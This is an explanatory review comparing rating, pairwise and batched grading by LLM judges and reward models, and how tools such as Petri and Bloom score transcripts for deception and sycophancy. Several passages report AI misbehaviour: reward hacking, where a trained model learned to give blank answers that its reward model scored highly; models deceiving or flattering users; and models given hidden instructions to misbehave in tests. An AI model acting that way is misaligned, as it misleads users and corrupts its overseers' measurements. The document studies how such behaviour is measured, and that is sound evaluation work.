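Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured how often rating responses individually and comparing them in pairs give different preferences. The language model Alpaca-7B wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated individual responses from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. People rated and compared a smaller sample. The table covers 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5 and 500 for people.

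| Result for the pair | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict from both protocols | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Ratings tie, comparison has a winner | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Ratings differ, comparison ties | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

The two protocols disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, mostly because one of them produced a tie. Even when both produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 34% of the time for human annotators, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

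The protocol explains only part of this. One annotator's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit if just one side called a tie, so many verdicts would have changed even if people had used the same protocol twice. The pairs on which the protocols disagreed also tended to be closer in quality.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked one. People judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, again using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

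| How people judged the result | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Training on comparisons looked twice as good when people judged the results by comparing them, but this advantage disappeared when they rated the results instead. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 did the judging. The comparison data contained nearly twice as many labels, which might explain an overall advantage but not why it depended on the evaluation method. Changing that method could therefore change which of two labelling protocols appears better.

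HelpSteer2 allowed a better-matched test, because it has human ratings and comparisons of the same responses. The two agreed much more closely than in Bansal and colleagues' data, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference. The closer agreement isn't surprising, since the annotators rated and compared the responses in the same task, and the researchers combined several people's judgments. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

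Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama 3.1 70B on these labels and tested them on RewardBench. The best regression model was 93.0% accurate. The best model trained only on comparisons gave more weight to strong preferences and was 92.7% accurate, while a version that ignored preference strength reached 91.5%.

Starting from the regression model and then training on comparisons gave 93.7%, so each kind of label seems to contain something the other lacks. In early tests, preferences inferred from ratings worked less well than real comparisons. Based on these results, an experimenter who already has good ratings or good comparisons has little reason to collect the other kind just to switch training methods, but having both may help slightly.

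### Reward models for one response, a pair or a group

Some reward models take two responses or a whole group as input instead of scoring one response at a time. *RewardAnything* (2025), for example, proposes a model that ranks a whole group in one call.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compared several of these options on a difficult test. Each of the test's 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition and a casual explanation, and prompts that each make one response the most suitable. The table shows how often a reward model put the most suitable response above one of the others, and how often it put that response above all three others.

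| Reward model | Correct on pairs | Correct best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained to score single responses | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ranking the group | 58.2% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scoring single responses | 43.8% | 20.0% |

The same untrained judge did much better when ranking responses than when scoring them one at a time, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because Zhou and Li count ties as errors. That is why single-item scoring did worse than random guessing, which would be right on 50% of pairs and 25% of groups. The trained reward model also scored responses one at a time and did best of all, so single-item scoring doesn't inherently produce poor results.

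Ranking a group may also make rewards more repeatable. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that when a judge assessed the same responses several times, the variance of their rewards was 0.026 with single-item scoring and 0.016 with group ranking. These figures do not measure how accurate the rewards were.

Reward models that write a critique before scoring can be more accurate, but they use more compute. On RM-Bench, Wang, Zeng and colleagues' best conventional reward model was 82.4% accurate. A model that first wrote a critique reached 84.2%, or 85.5% when it averaged 32 scores. Even a single critique took more than 100 times the compute, which makes such models impractical for much reinforcement learning.

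Several recent reward models write explanations but still learn from pairs of responses. *IRPM* (2026) describes one that reads a single response, writes a critique and gives a score. During training, it scores both responses in a pair several times, and the reward for each score depends on how it compares with the other response's scores. If the chosen response gets a 7 and the rejected one gets 5, 6 and 8 on different runs, the 7 is correctly higher than two of those three scores.

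*Think Before You Score* (2026) similarly uses pairs of generated images to teach the reward model to distinguish quality, then scores images one at a time during reinforcement learning. Pairwise verdicts at that stage could give contradictory rewards if they changed with the order of the images, and the number of calls would grow too quickly with the size of the group.

### Using pairs to teach a threshold

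A judge that makes yes-or-no decisions has to learn where the threshold lies. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, argue that ordinary labelled examples don't show this clearly. A passing response to one question and a failing response to another differ in many ways, so the judge can't learn from them which difference decided the label.

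Their method, CPA, creates a close counterpart for each labelled response. Suppose the criterion is whether advice is safe for the fabric, and the short jumper method passes. A model rewrites it to recommend bleach but keeps the style and length the same. Another model compares the two versions in both orders, and the program keeps the pair only if both verdicts match the intended labels. The judge then trains on the original single items and on both orders of the new pairs, but in use it scores only single items.

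Zangooei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on six criteria, including hallucination and criminal content. They report macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the yes and no labels equal weight.

| Training | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single-item and pairwise models, merged | 86.6 |
| Single items only | 87.9 |
| Single items and pairs together (CPA) | 90.4 |

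Pairs alone hardly helped, presumably because choosing the better of two responses doesn't teach a judge when to reject both. Adding pairs to single items improved the results on all six criteria. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from comparing responses and how much from seeing more of them.

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best commercial model not trained on these datasets' labels, averaged 78.6. But it beat the CPA judge on one criterion, whether a model called a tool with the right parameters.

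Earlier work on the judge Prometheus 2 found that merging two separately trained models worked better than training one model on both kinds of data. Zangooei and colleagues explain the difference by how strongly each kind of data constrains the model. Suppose a parameter's best value is 0 for single items and 1 for pairs. Merging the two models with equal weight always sets it to 0.5. If moving away from the best value increases the single-item loss nine times as fast as the pairwise loss, joint training on equal amounts of data sets it to about 0.1, which loses much less accuracy on single items. They argue that joint training helps when the pairs come from the same items as the single-item data, as in CPA, whereas Prometheus 2 used separate data.

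### Scoring solutions together during training

A *process reward model* checks a solution step by step, and training one usually requires labels for every step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train one without these labels. The model proposes where the first error is in each of about 13 maths solutions. A program puts all the solutions in one prompt and marks them according to the proposals, with a plus after each step before the first error and a minus after the step that contains it. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, calculates how probable these marks are, and training rewards proposals that make them more probable.

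The probability of each mark depends on the earlier solutions and their marks. Gadetsky and colleagues wanted this dependence because they expected the language model to judge more reliably with other solutions for reference. However, the joint score could also be very high if every solution received the same verdict, regardless of where the errors were, because another verdict is easy to predict after a dozen identical ones. The process reward model could therefore do well by marking the first step of every solution as wrong, or by marking every solution as free of errors.

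They fixed this with a penalty that applies when these two verdicts make up more than 75% of a batch, weighted by solution length. In a batch of 13 solutions of equal length, it applies when at least ten receive one of these verdicts. It can also penalize correct labels, since a batch of easy problems might contain ten perfect solutions, but it doesn't affect more varied batches.

Once trained, the model checks each solution separately. On four sets of maths problems, it scored 8 to 13 points higher at finding the first error than the original language model did when judging solutions one at a time. Gadetsky and colleagues attribute this gain to joint scoring, but they compare a trained model with an untrained one. A model trained on single-item scores would be a fairer baseline.

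### How labelling errors affect training

Random errors make a preference look weaker but don't reverse it. Suppose people would prefer B to A 90% of the time, which is a gap of 2.20 in Bradley-Terry scores. If 20% of the labels flip at random, B wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time and the gap shrinks to 1.05. A reward model then needs more labels to learn that people prefer B. If a share e of labels flip, the number needed to detect a small preference grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 2e)², or 2.8 when e is 20%.

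A reward model that scores one response at a time isn't given the order in which the judge read the responses, so it can't learn to favor a position. If the order was random, position bias only adds noise to the labels. But if one model's responses always came first, the reward model can learn to favor that model's style. A pairwise reward model can learn the position bias directly. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a pairwise model on both orders of each pair, its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.1%.

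If labels are biased towards a style, collecting more of them helps the reward model learn the bias more precisely rather than removing it, because style is part of every response in the training data. Tripathi and colleagues found that LLM judges are more easily swayed by style when they compare responses, so preference datasets labelled through such comparisons are particularly likely to have this bias.

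Training on human labels doesn't prevent reward models from favouring long responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues' reward model for English data preferred a short correct response to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the incorrect response was long. The drop was smaller for their multilingual reward model, from 84.7% to 78.3%. The annotation guidelines built on those for HelpSteer2, which penalised unnecessary length, but this evidently wasn't enough to remove the bias.

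LLM judges still gave higher scores to the chatbot trained with the English reward model, which had the stronger length bias. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 after training with the English reward model and to 69.8 with the multilingual one. The English reward model may have been better in other ways, or the judge may also favor long responses. In the earlier HelpSteer2 experiment, reinforcement learning made responses 27% longer, but scores also rose on a benchmark that corrects for length, so length didn't explain all of the improvement.

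Reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model's errors much more severely, because it keeps searching for outputs that earn a high reward. Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths using two process reward models. When the reward model had been trained on human labels, Qwen collapsed after about 30 rounds and began giving blank or nearly blank answers, which the reward model scored highly. When the reward model had been trained by joint scoring, Qwen lasted about 100 rounds before it learned to write a single sensible step and stop.

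## Grading model behaviour

A company that tests a chatbot for deception usually wants to know how often it deceives users, and whether it does so more often than the previous version. This is a rate, such as 3% of conversations, so a grader has to decide yes or no for each transcript (the record of one conversation or one agent's work). Harmful advice, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also call for a yes-or-no decision on each transcript.

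Pairwise verdicts don't measure how often a model misbehaves. If two models deceive users equally often, each will have the worse transcript in about half of all pairs, whether they deceive users in 1% of conversations or in 40%. Developers also want to compare results over long periods. Anthropic has used Petri, a set of automated behaviour tests, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. With pairwise comparison, each new model would need new verdicts against every old one. Scores given to transcripts one at a time can be reused, as long as the judge's standard hasn't drifted.

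Some tests also produce only one response, so there is nothing to compare it with. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for studying single-item scoring in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, their comparison of grading methods at the research organisation RAND.

### Detecting a small change with pairs

Pairs are still useful for detecting small changes in behaviour between two versions of a model. Suppose a developer runs both versions on the same 100 prompts, and the old version typically scores 4 out of 10 for sycophancy while the new one scores 5. If only scores of 7 or more count as sycophantic, the share of responses labelled sycophantic may not change. A judge that compares the two responses to each prompt might find the new version's response more sycophantic in 65 of the 100 pairs. If the versions were equally sycophantic, a split at least that uneven would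 occur less than 1% of the time. But the developer would need scores to find out whether either version is sycophantic enough to matter.

Comparing two versions of a model works best when both receive identical prompts. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation tool in which another model plays the user and reacts to whatever the tested model says. Two conversations that start from the same scenario can therefore diverge widely, and the new version might look worse only because the simulated user pushed it harder. For single-turn tests, Bloom can avoid this problem by sending every model the same prompt.

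### The same rate with different labels

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 transcripts in batches and flags 200 of them as deceptive. The experimenter then shuffles the transcripts into new batches and runs the judge again. This time, 60 of the flagged transcripts drop out and 60 others enter:

| | Flagged in the second run | Not flagged in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the first run | 140 | 60 |
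| Not flagged in the first run | 60 | 740 |

The deception rate is 20% both times, but 120 of the 1,000 labels have changed, a flip rate of 12%. This barely affects a chart of deception rates. But if a researcher reads the flagged transcripts to find out what triggers deception, 30% of those transcripts depend on the batching. A developer who removes flagged transcripts from a training set would also remove a different set each time.

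The changes would rarely cancel out exactly. If each of the 120 labels were equally likely to change in either direction, independently of the others, the rate would typically move by about 1.1 percentage points. That is close to the uncertainty from testing only 1,000 conversations (about 1.3 points), so a drop from 20% to 19% would be very weak evidence of improvement.

A judge's errors may cancel out for one model but not for another. Suppose people would flag 200 of 1,000 transcripts as deceptive, and the judge misses 60 of those but wrongly flags 60 others. It catches 70% of the deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 7.5% of the honest ones, yet its reported rate of 20% is correct. A new version of the model then deceives users in only 5% of conversations. With the same error rates, the judge would catch 35 of the 50 deceptive transcripts in a new sample of 1,000 and wrongly flag about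 71 of the 950 honest ones, for a reported rate of 10.6%. The reported rate would roughly halve, although the actual rate had fallen by three-quarters.

### When the rate moves too

Batching can also push most of the changed labels in one direction. The table covers four of the small judges that Xie and Alanwar tested on social media comments. It gives the share of comments each judge flagged as harmful and the share of decisions that differed between two random batchings.

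| Judge | Flagged alone | Flagged in batches | Decisions that change between batchings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49% | 31% | 13.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 59% | 43% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 60% | 13.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 48% | 48% | 16.2% |

GLM-4 is a real case of the pattern in the 1,000-transcript example. Its overall rate stayed at 48% when it graded the comments in batches, yet about one in six of its decisions changed from one batching to another. Gemma-4 had a slightly lower flip rate, but its overall rate fell by 18 points. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the flip rate between batchings how far the overall rate will move in a switch from single items to batches.

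If a company graded last year's chatbot one transcript at a time and this year's in batches, a shift like Gemma-4's would look like a large improvement in safety. Testing more conversations wouldn't correct the error, because the shift affects all of them.

Three of the four larger judges also flagged fewer comments in batches, by 9 to 17 points. According to Xie and Alanwar, Matter and colleagues had already found in 2024 that GPT-4 labelled violent speech less often in larger batches. But batching doesn't always lower the rate, since Qwen3-4B's rose slightly.

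Using the same batch size for every chatbot prevents the most obvious version of this mistake but may not be enough. If each batch contains transcripts from only one chatbot, a well-behaved chatbot's transcripts appear among other harmless ones, where a mild problem might stand out, while a badly behaved chatbot's appear among worse ones. If the judge contrasts neighbouring transcripts, the chatbots' measured rates of problems would be closer together than they should be. Mixing the transcripts at random would at least give every chatbot the same mix of neighbours on average.

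### How Petri and Bloom grade transcripts

Petri and Bloom avoid this problem by giving the judge one transcript at a time. In Petri, a researcher writes a short description of a scenario, and an *auditor* model turns it into a conversation with the model being tested, playing the user and simulating any tools. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, lists 38 built-in dimensions, including sycophancy, concerning behaviour and awareness of being tested. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each dimension and cites specific messages to justify each score.

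A Petri transcript can contain several branches of the same conversation, because the auditor can go back and try a different message. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge reads all the branches, including the abandoned ones. The score therefore applies to the whole audit, and a model that behaved well in the final branch can still get a bad score for an earlier one.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors to run 181 scenarios each, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judges from different companies (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every transcript once. Combining their scores reduces the influence of any one judge's strictness. Anthropic reports average scores with confidence intervals, but not how closely the judges agreed or whether a judge would give the same score on a second run.

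Petri's scores are absolute labels, but their averages depend on how many of the scenarios could plausibly bring out a behaviour, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. An average deception score therefore doesn't estimate how often a model deceives real users. Meridian Labs recommends looking at differences between runs, keeping the list of dimensions and their wording fixed, and repeating both sides of a comparison if either changes. If the judge changes, researchers can still compare results over time by having the new judge rescore old transcripts, without running the conversations again.

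Bloom measures one behaviour in more depth. It generates many scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour, runs the conversations, and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Another model then reads the scores and summaries for the whole set and writes a report. The individual scores are already fixed by then, so the report can't change that share.

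Gupta and colleagues report several checks on these scores:

- *Agreement with people.* They labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 judges with these labels. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers had refined the prompt by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped them.
- *Agreement between runs.* Several judges scored 50 transcripts five times each. The Claude models almost never changed a score, while GPT-5's varied considerably, especially for self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning.
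- *Sensitivity to real differences.* The researchers gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten unusual ways, such as flattering users. Bloom's scores clearly separated nine of these models from the ordinary versions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model turned out to do about as often.

A rank correlation of 0.86 doesn't guarantee an accurate rate, because it doesn't depend on how strict the judge is overall. The researchers partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Claude Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most often on low and high scores. But the check used only 40 transcripts across 12 behaviours, so it provides little evidence about any one behaviour.

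The scenarios also add variation. When the researchers ran each scenario five times, scores varied most for scenarios that averaged near the middle of the scale, and these are the most likely to cross the threshold from one run to the next. Changing how much the evaluating model reasoned also changed the ranking of four Claude models in a test of whether they favour themselves, although Sonnet 4.5 always ranked as the least biased. A Bloom rate is therefore meaningful only together with its configuration, which the researchers ask people to cite.

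### Several criteria in one prompt

Even when each transcript has its own prompt, the score on one criterion can affect the score on another. A Petri judge that has just given a transcript a 9 for concerning behaviour may be less likely to give it a 1 for deception, even if the model was completely open about what it did. This risk is lower in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer implementation of Bloom, because the judge gives only three scores, for the behaviour, awareness of being tested and the realism of the scenario.

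In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single answer. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts, so the second score added little information to the first.

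The gap probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a prompt. The experts rated most summaries as highly consistent, and scores that barely vary limit how strong a correlation can be. GPT-4 might also have based all its scores for a summary on one general impression, even in separate prompts. A further test isolates the effect better because it changes only the position of coherence in the list. GPT-3.5's rank correlation with the experts was 0.400 when it scored coherence first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 last. Earlier scores therefore seem to have made later ones slightly less accurate.

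The September 2026 paper *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares separate and shared prompts more directly. Its judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion in a rubric, with either one call per criterion or one call for the whole rubric. The paper measured accuracy as agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models, not with people. Accuracy and repeatability were each lower with a single call in seven of eight settings. The small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, changed most. With a single call, it accepted more of the criteria that an answer met, but also more of those it didn't.

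The researchers then used the verdicts as rewards to train other models. Judging the criteria together gave worse results in 10 of 16 comparisons, but no average changed by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Equal leniency towards every response to a question does little harm in this kind of training, but in a behaviour evaluation it directly changes the measured rate. The small effect on training is therefore weak evidence that judging criteria together is accurate enough to measure how often a model gives harmful advice.

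### Why a single rubric won at RAND

Dev and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since one call with a single rubric generally beat their more elaborate methods. Two of those methods split up the rubric. In *criteria decomposition*, a model rewrites the rubric as a set of subcriteria, and a program sets their weights by testing them on artificial examples. In the *list-of-items* method, the judge checks each required point in a separate call, and the program adds up the results.

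The table shows the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale, so lower is better. HarmBench contains model responses to harmful requests, and people labelled whether each one complied. BioTAQ contains answers to specialist biology questions.

| Judge | HarmBench, single rubric | HarmBench, decomposed | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, one call per point |
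|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.263 | 0.155 |

Decomposition made every judge worse on HarmBench, but it changed the question as well as the format. The human annotators had decided whether each response was harmful as a whole. A weighted sum of subcriteria might give a response that explains how to make a weapon some credit for adding a warning, although people would call the response harmful. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* kept the criteria and their reference labels the same and changed only the number of calls.

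Another RAND result suggests that rewriting the rubric can by itself increase a judge's error. When a model rewrote the HarmBench rubric in more detail but kept it as one prompt, GPT-4.1's error rose to 0.436, much higher than with decomposition. Four of the five judges had almost exactly this error, perhaps because the new rubric led them to give nearly every response the same score.

The list-of-items results on BioTAQ are a fairer comparison, because the experts' list of points stayed the same. Scoring each point in a separate call helped the three smaller judges and slightly hurt the two larger ones. This fits the finding that sharing a prompt affects a weak judge most. However, the test had only 48 answers, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement is clearly larger than the uncertainty. On another test, in which an agent had to order DNA online, separate calls increased the error of all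 five judges. The steps in that kind of task build on one another, so a judge that checks each step separately may lose useful context.

A developer who uses Petri could test its judge by scoring a sample of transcripts for deception alone and then again with the full list of dimensions. If the deception rate changes, the important dimensions need their own calls. Caching makes separate calls cheaper because they can share the transcript as a prefix. If a transcript has 20,000 tokens and each of 38 dimensions adds 200, one call for all of them uses 27,600 input tokens, while 38 separate calls without a cache use about 768,000. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the separate calls cost as much as about 107,000 uncached tokens, including the charge for saving the transcript. That is still nearly four times the price of one call, so it makes sense to separate only the few dimensions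 that a published rate depends on.
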